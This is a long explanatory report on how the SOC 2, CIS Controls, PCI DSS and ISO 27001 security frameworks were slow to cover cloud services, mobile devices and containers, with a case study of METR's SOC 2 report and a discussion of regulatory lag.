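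Data centres and cloud companies found another use for SAS 70 reports, which they could show to prospective customers, who worried mainly about security. According to ISACA, many large companies posted theirs online as a "seal of approval". When Amazon's cloud business completed a SAS 70 audit in November 2009, it announced that the audit covered "operational performance and security to safeguard customer data" (AWS, 2009). Customers also began to ask for the reports. Enterprise Systems Journal (2010) quoted the head of a Nashville scholarship-management company whose clients had wanted to know whether its data centre was "SAS 70-compliant".

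SAS 70 had no list of controls to comply with. The data centre's management decided which controls the auditor would examine, and ISACA notes that the auditor was forbidden to choose them. A data centre that never reviewed who had access to its systems could leave that subject out and still get a favourable report. The research firm Gartner (2010) said a report proved only that a provider was effectively performing "those controls that they paid the auditing firm to evaluate". Gartner attributed claims to be "SAS 70 certified" to ignorance or deception.

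Gartner accepted that a Type II report, which covered a period of time, was strong evidence that the chosen controls worked. A reply in Accounting Today's *Gartner Report on SAS 70 Audits Creates Confusion* objected that headlines blamed the audits when the real problem was misuse and ignorance. This is fair, but Gartner had counted accountants among the people misusing the audits.

### The move to SOC 2

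In 2011 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 with three kinds of report. SOC 1 serves SAS 70's original purpose of informing customers' financial auditors. SOC 2 covers security and related subjects, and SOC 3 is a shorter version that companies can publish. Chris Halterman, who chaired the AICPA task force for the criteria, wrote in the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) that customers had often requested SAS 70 reports on controls unrelated to their accounts. Accounting Today's *AICPA Offers Guidance on Next Generation of SAS 70* described SOC 2 as a response to the rapid growth of cloud computing and data outsourcing. Halterman's article made clear that SOC 2 was also a business opportunity for accountants.

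The AICPA already had criteria for judging a system's security, and it sponsored two certifications, SysTrust and WebTrust, which Gartner had suggested as alternatives to SAS 70. However, it lacked a security report that customers recognised. With SOC 2, companies still wrote their own controls, but auditors now compared them with published criteria and could object if something important was missing.

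In November 2011, AWS (2011) replaced its SAS 70 report with a SOC 1 report, which is meant for financial auditors, and again presented it as evidence that controls to safeguard customer data were working. By February 2013, the Cloud Security Alliance had endorsed SOC reports for cloud providers and published advice on when to use each kind, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

### Criteria and points of focus

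The current criteria date from April 2017. The AICPA built them around COSO, a general framework for internal control that companies mostly use for financial reporting, according to IAS Plus' *AICPA proposed revision of trust services criteria*. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* lists 61 criteria, 33 of which apply to a report on security alone. Of those 33, 17 come from COSO and cover matters such as ethics, board oversight and risk assessment. The other 16 are closer to everyday security work, such as controlling access, detecting incidents and managing changes to systems. None is specifically about the cloud, mobile devices or containers.

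Each criterion comes with more specific advice, called "points of focus". Criterion CC6.2, for example, doesn't mention periodic access reviews, but one of its points of focus does. A point of focus under CC6.7, which covers the movement of information, is to protect laptops, smartphones and tablets. These points are optional, and management can adapt them or consider something else instead. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) says that use of the criteria "does not require an assessment of whether each point of focus is addressed". The points are therefore supplementary guidance, much like the PCI Council's supplements, although the AICPA prints them in the same document as the criteria.

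This arrangement let the AICPA update its advice in 2022 without changing the criteria. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria and SOC 2* (2022) lists new technologies and changing threats among the reasons. The revised points on access extend to system and service accounts, which are used by software rather than people. New points cover software patches and, because of ransomware, threats to data recovery. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* describes another new point, on assessing how new or significantly changed architectures affect security before using them.

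That last point is close to a general rule for new technology, and it would clearly apply to a company moving from virtual machines to containers. But it is optional, so an auditor who objected would have to argue that the company's controls did not meet the criterion itself. The AICPA was still offering the 2022 text in November 2026.

### A company on someone else's cloud

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs its evaluation platform on AWS and uses Kubernetes to manage containers there. Its SOC 2 report therefore had to account for the part of the security work that AWS performs.

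A SOC 2 report can present a company's supplier in two ways. With the inclusive method, the report describes both organisations and the auditor tests controls at both, as Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains. With the carve-out method, the auditor leaves the supplier's services out of the examination. The company must still say what the supplier does and what types of control it expects the supplier to have, according to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*.

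METR used the carve-out method. Few companies use the inclusive method, according to Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a help page for people writing these reports. It would be impractical for AWS to let in the auditors of every company it hosts. SANS Institute's *SOC 2 & AWS Shared Responsibility* describes the usual solution, in which the company's report assigns physical security to AWS and the company promises to review AWS's SOC 2 report.

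METR lists only two controls that it expects of AWS: protecting the data centres and destroying old hardware. It depends on AWS for much more, including running the software that controls its containers, through AWS's managed Kubernetes service, and keeping customers' virtual machines apart. The auditor didn't evaluate the two listed controls, and its opinion holds only if AWS had them in place.

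To find out whether AWS did, the reader needs AWS's report. AWS issues two SOC 2 reports a year, according to its *SOC FAQs*, each covering 12 months and usually coming out nine or ten weeks after the period ends. On 1 August 2025, the date METR's report describes, the latest AWS report available covered the period to 31 March. The next one, which covered 1 August, was due in late November, a few weeks before METR's auditor signed. It included 185 services, according to AWS, so a careful reader would also check that the services METR uses were among them.

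AWS's report doesn't settle everything either, because AWS leaves some controls to its customers. These include logging, monitoring, user access and vulnerability management, according to the compliance software company Secureframe. METR's report covers METR's work in these areas, but is confusing about who does what. It describes AWS as responsible for "designing and configuring" the architecture of METR's system, which is normally the customer's job, but elsewhere explains how METR's own staff make and approve changes to the infrastructure.

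Many companies also leave some controls to their customers, and must list those controls under either method. For example, a company that sells payroll software may expect each customer to close the accounts of employees who leave. If a customer forgets, a former employee may still be able to look up everyone's salary, while the software company's SOC 2 report shows nothing wrong. METR's report assigns no controls to users. The report of ANS (2025), a British provider of managed IT services, is more typical because management's assertion in it depends on controls at both customers and subcontractors.

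Other limits are easy to overlook. METR's scope excludes developers' test environments. METR also changed the main software service it used for evaluations after 1 August, and the report mentions this in a short note some way after the auditor's opinion.

The criteria also don't require a company to disclose how well it isolates its containers. The shop from the PCI DSS example, with its website and card database in separate containers, could get a favourable SOC 2 report from an auditor who never asked about the containers. A customer who cares about isolation would have to look for a relevant control in the report and read how the auditor tested it. Customers can also ask for a report that covers more specific criteria. The Cloud Security Alliance has published a sample SOC 2 report in which the auditor also gives an opinion on controls from the Alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue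 for cloud services.

### The CIS Controls, from 2009 to version 8.1

The CIS Controls started as a short list of the most important defences. The Center for Internet Security's *The Ongoing Evolution of the CIS Critical Security Controls* dates the work to 2008, when companies, government agencies and individual experts began it together. They published a first draft of 20 controls in February 2009 as the Consensus Audit Guidelines. The list later became known as the SANS Top 20, after a security training company. It had reached version 5 by 2014, according to the timeline in Arctic Wolf's *CIS Controls*. The Center took over with version 6 in 2015 and published version 7 in 2018, version 8 in 2021 and version 8.1 in June 2024.

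The Center also writes benchmarks. SANS Institute's *Group Purchasing* distinguishes these from the Controls as guidelines for configuring particular systems and software. The Center published one for Docker in 2015 and one for Kubernetes in 2017, years before the 2021 rewrite. Benchmarks are specific enough for a company to check many of the settings automatically. The Docker benchmark, for instance, advises against running containers in "privileged" mode, which removes most of the barriers between a container and its host.

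Companion guides are broader, and explain how each Control applies to a technology and where it doesn't fit. The Center for Internet Security issued guides on the cloud and on mobile devices for version 7, so companies had this advice before the Controls themselves were updated for those technologies. It has since used the same format for AI. Its *Applying the CIS Controls to Real‑World AI Environments* presents the format as a way to give advice "without introducing a new framework". Two security vendors helped write the AI guides, much as sellers of virtualisation software had helped the PCI Council.

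Version 8 changed the Controls to suit companies that no longer owned all their equipment. The first control in version 7 was an inventory of hardware on the company's network. In version 8 it covers "enterprise assets", which include mobile devices and assets in the cloud. According to SecurityMetrics' *What’s changed in CIS Controls (v8)*, the Center reorganised the list by activity instead of by type of asset, which reduced it from 20 controls to 18, and gave more attention to cloud services and service providers. Managing service providers became a separate control.

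MOREnet's *CIS Critical Controls Version 8.1* describes the change as a move from defending devices to protecting data. The reason is that when an employee uses their own phone to open a work file in an online storage service, the company is still responsible for the file, even though it may not own the phone, the network or the server.

Containers got less attention. One safeguard, 16.7, recommends standard secure settings for the infrastructure behind a company's applications and mentions containers among the examples. A company has to consult the benchmarks for the specific settings. The Center also kept the companion guides and published new editions of the cloud and mobile guides for version 8.

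Version 8.1 was a smaller update. The Center for Internet Security's *CIS Critical Security Controls Version 8.1* lists revised asset classes, clearer safeguard descriptions and a new "Govern" category, which the Center took from a framework by NIST, the American standards agency.

### Auditors' judgement or optional advice

If the shop had started using containers in 2016, it could have written controls for isolating them straight away for a SOC 2 report, and its auditor could have tested those controls that year, without either of them waiting for a committee. This is an advantage for companies that adopt a technology early, and for customers who want some independent evidence about it.

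The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot tell when auditors learned to ask the right questions. ISO 27001 was slow to name the cloud, but anyone can look up when it did, whereas any delay with SOC 2 depends on what each auditor knows. The AICPA knew of this problem from the start. In 2011 Halterman told auditors to make sure they knew enough about the subject before accepting the work, and to bring in specialists if necessary. A year earlier, Gartner had doubted that accountants were the best people to assess every kind of IT risk. Companies also have a reason to choose controls they expect to pass, and an auditor new to containers may not notice what is missing.

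The Docker benchmark would have given the shop precise instructions in 2016, regardless of what its auditor knew. The Center can publish such advice quickly because it is voluntary and won't make thousands of companies fail their next audit. For the same reason, the advice may not reach the companies that most need it. A benchmark can also go out of date with the next version of the software.

The two approaches work better together. METR's SOC 2 report includes "CIS testing" in its process for finding vulnerabilities, presumably against the Center's benchmarks. When a company writes a benchmark into its own controls, the auditor has something specific to test and can report any failure to follow it as an exception. The AICPA's 2022 revision also addressed when a company should disclose the frameworks it uses, and EY advised companies to consider whether following a framework amounted to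 a commitment to customers. But the company still chooses whether to include a benchmark in its controls. If the shop never mentioned the Docker benchmark, its auditor could still give a favourable opinion, and a customer would notice the omission only if they already knew about the benchmark.

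## How long the gaps lasted, and why

ISO published a standard with advice on cloud services nine years after Amazon launched its cloud, and took 16 years to write a control on them. The lag could also be counted as zero, because ISO's existing controls on suppliers already covered cloud providers. All three figures are defensible, so a claim that a catalogue lagged by some number of years means little without an explanation of what was measured.

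Lag is the date of a milestone minus the date on which the technology arrived. Four milestones are worth dating:

- the first official guidance, which is any advice on the technology from the body behind the catalogue, even a page or two in a document about something else
- the first document devoted to the technology
- the first binding text that names the technology or clearly describes it
- the expiry of the old text, after which nobody can pass an assessment against the version that left the technology out

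### Launch or adoption

Amazon opened its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), which rents out virtual machines, in August 2006. Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007, and Docker, which made containers popular, came out in March 2013. These dates are easy to check, but none of the products was the first of its kind. Office workers carried laptops and BlackBerry phones well before 2007, which is presumably why ISO already had a control on mobile computing in 2005. The PCI Security Standards Council described partitions that share one operating system in June 2011. If that counts as advice on containers, it came 21 months before Docker's release, not five years after it.

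Measuring from launch dates is also a little unfair to standards bodies, which can hardly be expected to write rules for a product that few people use. The lag could instead be measured from wide adoption, but it would then depend on who is surveyed and what share counts as wide. Eurostat found that 19% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used cloud services in 2014, and about 45% in 2023. Measuring from 2014 cuts the lag of ISO's cloud control from 16 years to eight, but if wide adoption means half of those businesses, the control came early.

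Smartphones spread faster. According to the Pew Research Center, 35% of American adults had one in 2011 and 56% in 2013. Containers spread faster still, at least among respondents to surveys by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the industry body behind Kubernetes. The share running containers in live systems rose from 23% in 2016 to 73% in 2018. The PCI Council therefore published its first text on containers, in April 2018, at about the time they became normal in that group. But those respondents were mostly enthusiasts, and a typical company would have been years behind them.

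### Twelve gaps

The table counts lags from launch, which makes them longer than counting from any of these adoption dates would. Figures in brackets are years. "G" means that general wording in the catalogue already applied to the technology before any text named it, or still applies without naming it. A dash means there is no firm date. The CIS Controls are voluntary, so their "binding" column gives the date when the Controls themselves covered the technology.

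| Technology and catalogue | First official guidance | First dedicated document | First binding text | Old text expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud: PCI DSS | June 2011 (4.8) | February 2013 (6.5) | March 2022 (15.6) G | March 2024 (17.6) |
| Cloud: ISO 27001 | December 2015 (9.3) | December 2015 (9.3) | October 2022 (16.2) G | October 2025 (19.2) |
| Cloud: SOC 2 | – | – | None, G | Not applicable |
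| Cloud: CIS Controls | Before 2021 | Before 2021 | 2021 (about 15) | Not applicable |
| Mobile: PCI DSS | – | – | March 2022 (14.8) G | March 2024 (16.8) |
| Mobile: ISO 27001 | Before launch | – | 2005 (before launch) | – |
| Mobile: SOC 2 | By April 2017 (9.8) | – | None, G | Not applicable |
| Mobile: CIS Controls | Before 2021 | Before 2021 | 2021 (about 14) G | Not applicable |
| Containers: PCI DSS | April 2018 (5.1) | September 2022 (9.5) | March 2022 (9.0) G | March 2024 (11.0) |
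| Containers: ISO 27001 | July 2026 (13.3) | – | None, G | Not applicable |
| Containers: SOC 2 | – | – | None, G | Not applicable |
| Containers: CIS Controls | 2015 (about 2) | 2015 (about 2) | 2021 (about 8) G | Not applicable |

Several table entries make the catalogues look more responsive than they were. ISO's 2026 entry for containers is a passing mention in ISO 27017, and the PCI entry for March 2022 only lists containers among the components in scope. The International Telecommunication Union published its version of ISO 27017 five months before ISO did, so the first cloud guidance from that project took slightly under nine years.

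Ten of the twelve rows have a G, so the table mostly measures how long the frameworks took to name a technology. For example, a merchant who put card numbers in the cloud in 2008 was subject to PCI DSS all along. The clearest exception is the CIS Controls' treatment of the cloud. Their old hardware inventory requirement covered an employee's phone on the office wireless network, but not a server rented from Amazon.

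The Center for Internet Security, the PCI Council and ISO all added the cloud to the main text of their catalogues between 2021 and October 2022. These dates are surprisingly close, given that the three bodies have very different procedures and the Council first gave advice on the cloud more than four years before ISO did.

### Where the time went

A standards body can lose time in five ways. It may not notice that it needs new text, or it may wait for practice to settle. Drafting and agreeing the text takes time, and the finished text may have to wait for the next scheduled revision. Finally, organisations that passed under the old version get time to adapt.

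#### Before drafting began

The PCI container guidance, the easiest case to break down, came out 114 months after Docker. The Council's 2021 special interest group wrote it, as Malone noted in announcing it, and the security blogger raesene (2022), in *PCI Guidance for containers and container orchestration tools*, also dated the start of the work to 2021. Even if the group began on the first of January, it took only 20 months. The other 94 months, more than four-fifths of the total, passed before it started.

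The 2018 edition of the cloud guidelines was similar. According to its change log, a 2017 group did the revision, so the work took at most 16 months. In Dark Reading's *PCI Security Standards Council Publishes Guidelines on Cloud Computing*, the Council's technology chief, Troy Leach, attributed the timing to "tremendous growth" in the use of cloud services since 2013 and to new features. Those are reasonable grounds for an update, but waiting for them means the work starts after companies have already adopted the technology.

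Nobody knows whether the Council spent those 94 months overlooking containers, deliberately waiting, or some of both. Its members choose topics by vote, so they may have picked subjects that seemed more urgent. BSI's *Application containers impacting the PCI compliance status* said that service providers were watching containers with interest as the technology matured "month after month", and that it was easy to see why the Council needed to give recommendations. The technology may have been changing too quickly for earlier advice to last.

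#### Waiting for practice to settle

The Council's virtualisation guidelines give this explanation some support. They describe the risks of evolving technologies as often less well understood than those of older ones, and warn that there is no "one-size-fits-all" way to configure a virtual system to meet PCI DSS. They also list immature monitoring tools among the risks. A precise requirement would have been hard to write in those circumstances, because an assessor needs something definite to test.

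Three bodies added the cloud to their catalogues at nearly the same time, which also suggests that procedure didn't determine the dates. Their procedures were so different that they would probably have finished years apart. By 2021 the division of work between cloud providers and customers was familiar, and the pandemic had just sent office workers home, which made it hard to keep treating the company network as the normal case. However, the bodies also read each other's work, and three dates are too few to rule out coincidence.

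#### Drafting by consensus

Practitioners tend to blame the committees that write the frameworks. Howlett (2021), a chief information security officer, complained in *When Will Security Frameworks Catch Up With the New Cybersecurity Normal?* that large frameworks take "years or even decades to update" because of bureaucracy, public comment periods and revisions. He noted that NIST's catalogue devoted 23 controls to physical and environmental protection but only one each to remote and wireless access. Counting controls is a crude measure, since a single control can be long, but it does show how a catalogue can cover a subject and give it the wrong weight. The article appeared in November 2021, three months before the new ISO 27002.

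The evidence that drafting is slow is mixed. The second edition of ISO 27017 took about four years, which supports Howlett. The PCI groups took less than two years, but they were writing advice, and people argue less over text that cannot make them fail an audit.

Consultation also has benefits. According to *Trapped in a frame* (Stone and Reid, 2023), the first update to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide first published in 2014, drew more than 200 written comments, and more than 1,200 people gave feedback. Stone and Reid, who work on security at Google Cloud, think much of the framework's value lay in this process, because it made security professionals discuss which standards were essential.

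#### Revision cycles

In 2010 the PCI Council lengthened the revision cycle for PCI DSS from two years to three after merchants and others in the industry complained that the schedule was too tight, according to Dark Reading's *PCI Standards Stretched To Three-Year Cycle* (2010). The Council's general manager, Bob Russo, explained that merchants freeze their systems from late September to prepare for the Christmas shopping season, so the Council also moved the date on which new versions take effect to January. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, did not think the longer cycle would make the standard fall behind, because she foresaw no brand-new technology environments "except in the mobile world", but Docker came out less than three years later.

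The PCI Security Standards Council's *Lifecycle for Changes to PCI DSS and PA-DSS* divides the three-year cycle into eight stages. A new version comes out in the autumn and takes effect on 1 January. The formal feedback period opens about a year after publication, and the Council then spends several months sorting thousands of comments. It drafts the next version over the following winter, reviews it in early summer and publishes it that autumn.

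A technology that appears late in a revision cycle can miss that cycle's new version. When Docker appeared in March 2013, the Council was due to be finishing its drafts of version 3.0. The next feedback period would have opened in November 2014 and led to a new version in autumn 2016. The cycle can therefore explain only about three and a half of the nine years that containers took to appear in the standard.

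The revision cycle explains even less about the delay in covering the cloud. The PCI Security Standards Council published its cloud supplement in February 2013, version 3.0 of the standard nine months later, and versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.2.1 in 2015, 2016 and 2018. It therefore had at least four opportunities to list cloud components before it did so in version 4.0 in 2022. The Council could also make "out-of-cycle" changes for critical issues, according to its own FAQ (PCI Security Standards Council, 2012). Since it called the eventual addition a clarification, it probably thought the existing wording was good enough.

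At ISO the revision cycle mattered more. EC2 was seven years old when the 2013 edition came out without a cloud control. The next edition took another nine years and the transition to it three more, which together make up 144 of the 230 months between EC2's launch and the expiry of the last certificate under the 2013 edition. ISO's climate change amendment shows that it can add a sentence between editions, but someone has to request one for a new technology.

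#### Time for certificate holders

The transition period is the only part of the delay that a standards body sets and announces in advance. The PCI Council's transition periods have grown longer. Version 2.0 came out in October 2010, took effect on 1 January 2011 and became compulsory at the end of that year, according to LexBlog's *PCI 2.0 Released* (2010). Merchants therefore had 14 months from publication. For version 4.0, they had 24 months before the old version expired and 36 months for most of the new requirements. Version 4.0 was a much larger change, which may justify the longer transition.

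In early 2025, two companies could both hold valid ISO 27001 certificates even though an auditor had checked only one of them against the cloud control, so customers could easily misread what a certificate covered.

#### The auditors' own delay

Even the last column does not show when auditors became competent to judge the technology. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, written by a security professional with more than 20 years' experience, argues that much of the compliance workforce has little or no understanding of cloud services, containers or automation. It also cites a finding by the security company Sysdig that 60% of containers exist for a minute or less. An assessor who samples from a list of systems may find that none of the sampled systems still exist.

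Assessors can work around this by examining the image, which is the stored template a company starts its containers from, and the tool that launches it. BSI notes that the PCI Council's recommendations focus on both for the same reason. But assessors have to know to ask about them. Neither Resilient Cyber's account, which is based on experience rather than a survey of assessors, nor any catalogue's publication date can show how common the problem is.

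### The pacing problem

Legal scholars have long described a similar gap between technology and legislation, usually called the pacing problem. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) defines it as the notion that innovation is increasingly outpacing laws and regulations. The argument is that technology is speeding up while the institutions that make rules are slowing down because legislatures rarely return to a subject once they have dealt with it and agencies must produce more and more analysis to justify a rule.

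The catalogues fit the second part quite well. The PCI Council went from a two-year cycle to a three-year one, and then took more than eight years to go from version 3.0 to 4.0. The interval between ISO's editions grew from eight years to nine.

There is less evidence that the gap is growing. The Council's first official advice came 58 months after launch for EC2 and 61 months after launch for Docker, which is nearly the same. Two technologies are not enough to establish a trend, but we would expect a bigger difference if standards bodies were falling further behind.

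Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, is sceptical of the image of a race between law and technology, because that image treats both as having a measurable stage of progress. An earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, argues that people who say the law has failed to keep up rarely define what keeping up would mean. Most new technology requires no change in the law. Murder is illegal whatever the weapon, and the latest model of car is subject to the same traffic rules as the previous one.

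Bennett Moses instead asks what kind of problem a technology causes, and distinguishes four:

1. People may need a special rule to restrict or encourage something that was previously impossible.
2. It may be uncertain how an existing rule applies.
3. A rule may cover too much or too little. If a park bans vehicles to keep out noise and fumes, the ban would also exclude a silent, harmless "bubble car", but might miss a noisy hovercraft that flies over the park.
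4. A rule may be obsolete because the assumption behind it is no longer true.

This is more useful for control catalogues than a single figure for lag. The first problem comes up when a company leaves a cloud provider and has to recover its data. A general control on suppliers might not prompt the company to plan for this, but ISO's cloud control does. The old PCI rule of one primary function per server caused the second problem when companies began to use virtual machines. On a strict reading, it also caused the third, because it banned arrangements that the Council was willing to accept. Requiring a personal firewall on a smartphone comes close to the fourth, because the rule is written for a device that works like an office computer.

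Better drafting would not have prevented the trouble with "server". The word was clear until virtualisation separated the physical machine from the operating system running on it. Bennett Moses discusses a similar example, the word "mother", which was clear until in vitro fertilisation made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to give birth. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that all language can become unclear in this way, however carefully one writes.

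Bennett Moses concludes that technology-neutral wording works for the technologies that exist when it is written, but is unreliable for later ones. Fair treatment of new technology depends on courts, agencies and law reform bodies that keep interpreting and repairing the rules. In compliance, assessors interpret the rules and standards bodies repair them. "System component" is a better term than "server", but someone will still have to decide what it means for the next technology.

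### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, offered a different explanation in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, recounts his argument that society can control a technology in its early stages but doesn't yet know enough about its possible harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". On this view, some lag is unavoidable because the knowledge needed to write a good rule comes from using the technology.

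The move to containers illustrates the second half of the dilemma. If the PCI Council had made all its 2022 recommendations compulsory, merchants would have had to rebuild working systems or wait for the developers of Kubernetes to add the missing features. In 2014, when few merchants used Kubernetes, the same requirements would have required almost no rework, but the Council would have had little idea which ones to write.

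Waiting doesn't by itself teach regulators more about a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the tension between knowledge and control goes deeper than Collingridge's version, which concentrates on the order of events. It points to work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that emphasizes uncertainty instead. A standards body that waits without collecting evidence on how the technology fails may know no more when it acts.

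Genus and Stirling think researchers cite the dilemma far more often than they read Collingridge's answers to it. He recommended keeping several technical options open, so that nobody depends on just one, and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. The PCI supplements are easy to correct, since the Council could rewrite its cloud advice twice without any merchant having failed an assessment merely for ignoring the earlier version. A binding requirement is harder to withdraw, especially after thousands of companies have paid to meet it.

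### The case for waiting

Some writers argue that delay is often good. Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) borrows an argument from the economics of investment. A company considering a new factory doesn't know what the factory will earn and can't recover all the money if it changes its mind. It can usually postpone the decision to learn more, so the option to wait has value. The post suggests that the same reasoning applies to regulation.

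A simple calculation makes the argument clearer. Suppose that a new requirement would cost merchants an amount *C*, which they can't get back, and that it has a probability *p* of proving useful. If it is useful, it brings a benefit *B*. The standards body can impose it now, for an expected gain of *pB* − *C*. Or it can wait until it knows, and impose the requirement only if it is useful. Waiting then allows some harm in the meantime, *L*, and the expected gain is *p*(*B* − *L* − *C*). Waiting is better when

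(1 − *p*)*C* > *pL*

The body setting a requirement should wait if the expected saving from not imposing a useless requirement exceeds the expected harm from being late with a useful one. If the requirement would cost $10 million and has an even chance of being useful, the body should wait unless it expects the delay of a useful requirement to cause more than $10 million of harm. If the chance of being useful rises to 80%, more than $2.5 million of harm would justify acting at once.

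For the same reason, it makes sense to publish guidance before requirements. Guidance doesn't force anyone to spend anything, so *C* is small and a standards body can risk being wrong. The argument for waiting therefore supports delaying requirements much better than delaying guidance. It is a reasonable defence of the Council's decision not to make its container recommendations compulsory in 2022, but a weak defence of publishing so few of them for the first nine years.

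*Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* (2010), an essay in the Houston Law Review, makes the related argument that lawmakers should regulate technologies that are still taking shape "differently and probably less". Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, sees a pattern from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, in which a breakthrough provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation. Dickinson argues that the resulting laws protect established companies, discourage experiments and replace long-standing principles with "bespoke but brittle rules". Dickinson would rather rely on the common law, the general principles that courts apply to each new case.

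The PCI rule on servers was brittle in this way. A container isolation requirement written in 2014 might have described Docker as it was that year and caused the same trouble later. Rules can also outlast their purpose. Stone and Reid compare security frameworks to the scaffolding over New York's pavements, which dates from a 1980 law passed after falling masonry killed a young woman. The city now has more than two million feet of it, and they argue that builders put it up by habit, whether or not it is needed.

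SOC 2 is the closest equivalent to Dickinson's common law, since its general criteria leave each new technology to the auditor's judgement. But courts publish their reasons, so when one court applies an old principle to a new machine, other courts can follow the decision and a higher court can overturn it. An auditor who decides that a company's container isolation is adequate records this, if at all, in a report for that company's customers, which the next auditor may never see. General criteria can therefore stay unchanged for years without auditors developing a shared understanding of how they apply.

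The comparison with investment also has a weakness. A company that postpones a factory bears most of the cost of the delay. When a standards body postpones a requirement, merchants save money, while cardholders and banks bear much of the harm if attackers exploit the gap. Merchants asked for the longer PCI cycle and got it. The payment brands, which approve the Council's work, do have an interest in preventing fraud. But a body that hears mainly about *C* is likely to underestimate *L*, which depends on what attackers did while the requirement was missing.

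## What happened to security while the catalogues were behind

There is no good estimate of how many breaches happened because a control catalogue was out of date. Even a single breach is hard to attribute, because other failures look the same from outside. Suppose attackers break into the website of the shop in the earlier examples and get from its container into the one that holds the card numbers. Newspapers would report that a certified company had lost its customers' card numbers, whatever the cause. If the shop met every requirement and none called for stronger isolation, the outdated catalogue is at least partly to blame. If a requirement did call for it and the assessor passed the shop anyway, the audit was poor. If the shop had the isolation but switched it off a month after the audit, the shop failed to maintain the control.

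The American retailer Target shows the difficulty. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) recounts that auditors certified the company under PCI DSS in September 2013, two months before a massive breach. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) attributes the breach to insecure practices inside Target's networks, an account that fits any of the three explanations.

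### What companies could use in the meantime

Companies could get advice on cloud security before ISO published its own. The Cloud Security Alliance released the first version of its Cloud Controls Matrix in April 2010, less than four years after Amazon launched EC2. The Matrix is a catalogue of controls for cloud services that matches each control to entries in other catalogues, such as ISO 27001 and PCI DSS. In 2011 the Alliance added STAR, a public registry where cloud providers post their answers to a questionnaire based on the Matrix. Nobody outside the company checks the answers at the basic level, but an outside assessor does at the next level, usually as part of an ISO 27001 or SOC 2 audit. The Alliance has since extended the registry to AI.

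NIST published its definition of cloud computing, SP 800-145, in September 2011. It is a few pages long and contains no controls, but it distinguishes between renting computing power, renting a platform for running one's own programs, and using finished software. The PCI Council adopted NIST's definition in its 2013 cloud guidelines, which use the same three categories to divide security work between merchant and provider.

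The US government went further in December 2011 by setting up FedRAMP, a programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use. An accredited assessor tests each service against controls selected from SP 800-53, NIST's general control catalogue, and other agencies can reuse the result. Providers that wanted federal customers therefore faced binding cloud requirements more than ten years before the cloud appeared in PCI DSS or ISO 27001. This suggests that the older catalogues could have moved faster, although FedRAMP had an easier task because it served a single customer that could refuse to buy and it adapted an existing catalogue.

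NIST published a guide to container security, SP 800-190, in September 2017, four and a half years after Docker came out and five years before the PCI Council's supplement. It advises companies to put containers on the same host only if they have a similar purpose and sensitivity. The shop could have learned from it in 2017 that its website and card database should not share a machine.

The older frameworks later used some of the Alliance's work too. It contributed to the second edition of ISO 27017, and some SOC 2 reports cover the Matrix. But it is harder to show that any particular control in these frameworks came from the Matrix.

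All this advice was voluntary outside federal contracts, so if the catalogues' delay caused harm, it was probably mostly at companies that did only what their auditors asked for.

### Following the text to the letter

Stevens and colleagues imagined such a company, one that meets every requirement as written and does nothing more, and looked for the security problems it would still have. Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, examined version 3.2 of PCI DSS, the Internal Revenue Service's rules for protecting tax data, and a standard for the computers that run the North American electricity grid. At least three of them read each standard line by line, and they dropped any problem they could not all agree on.

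They found 148 problems, which they sorted by cause:

| Cause | Tax data | PCI DSS | Electricity grid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process not specified in enough detail | 27 | 29 | 20 | 76 |
| Following the text leaves data exposed | 37 | 7 | 1 | 45 |
| Wording open to different readings | 14 | 10 | 0 | 24 |
| Impossible to enforce as written | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 81 | 46 | 21 | 148 |

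The researchers then showed 49 of the problems to four experts who worked with the standards. The experts confirmed 36, called 10 plausible and rejected three. The one PCI expert confirmed 18 of the 20 he saw. These rates may not hold for the rest of the list, because the researchers chose the 49 to include most of the serious problems.

Only some of the problems come from the age of the text. In the tax rules, seven problems concerned cloud storage and five concerned portable devices, which the researchers linked to the spread of both. Forty of the 81 problems were in a section copied from an old edition of SP 800-53, which NIST had since updated twice. That section still required regular password changes, although research had found that this encourages people to write the new ones down. Outdated rules can therefore do harm through what they keep as well as what they leave out, since an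 agency with no rule on password changes might have made a better choice.

PCI DSS had a few problems of this sort. One rule restricted "CGI scripts", an early way of running programs on a web server, although many newer kinds of application could reach card data just as easily. But most of its problems were missing details. For example, the standard required merchants to fix the weaknesses that a penetration test uncovered, but set no deadline. An assessor told the researchers that companies often put this work off, then assign one or two people to it full-time for the 30 to 40 days before the next inspection. The rule had this flaw from the day the Council published it, so faster revision would help only if someone noticed the omission.

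The study is limited as evidence of harm because it did not count breaches and judged each document on its own. The electricity expert pointed out that other standards in the same family cover some of the gaps. New York City officials, who checked the tax rules against their own network, had extra protections that the rules do not require. Still, the assumption that organisations follow the text literally has some basis in practice. All four experts had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists, although NIST insists that nobody should use compliance programmes that way.

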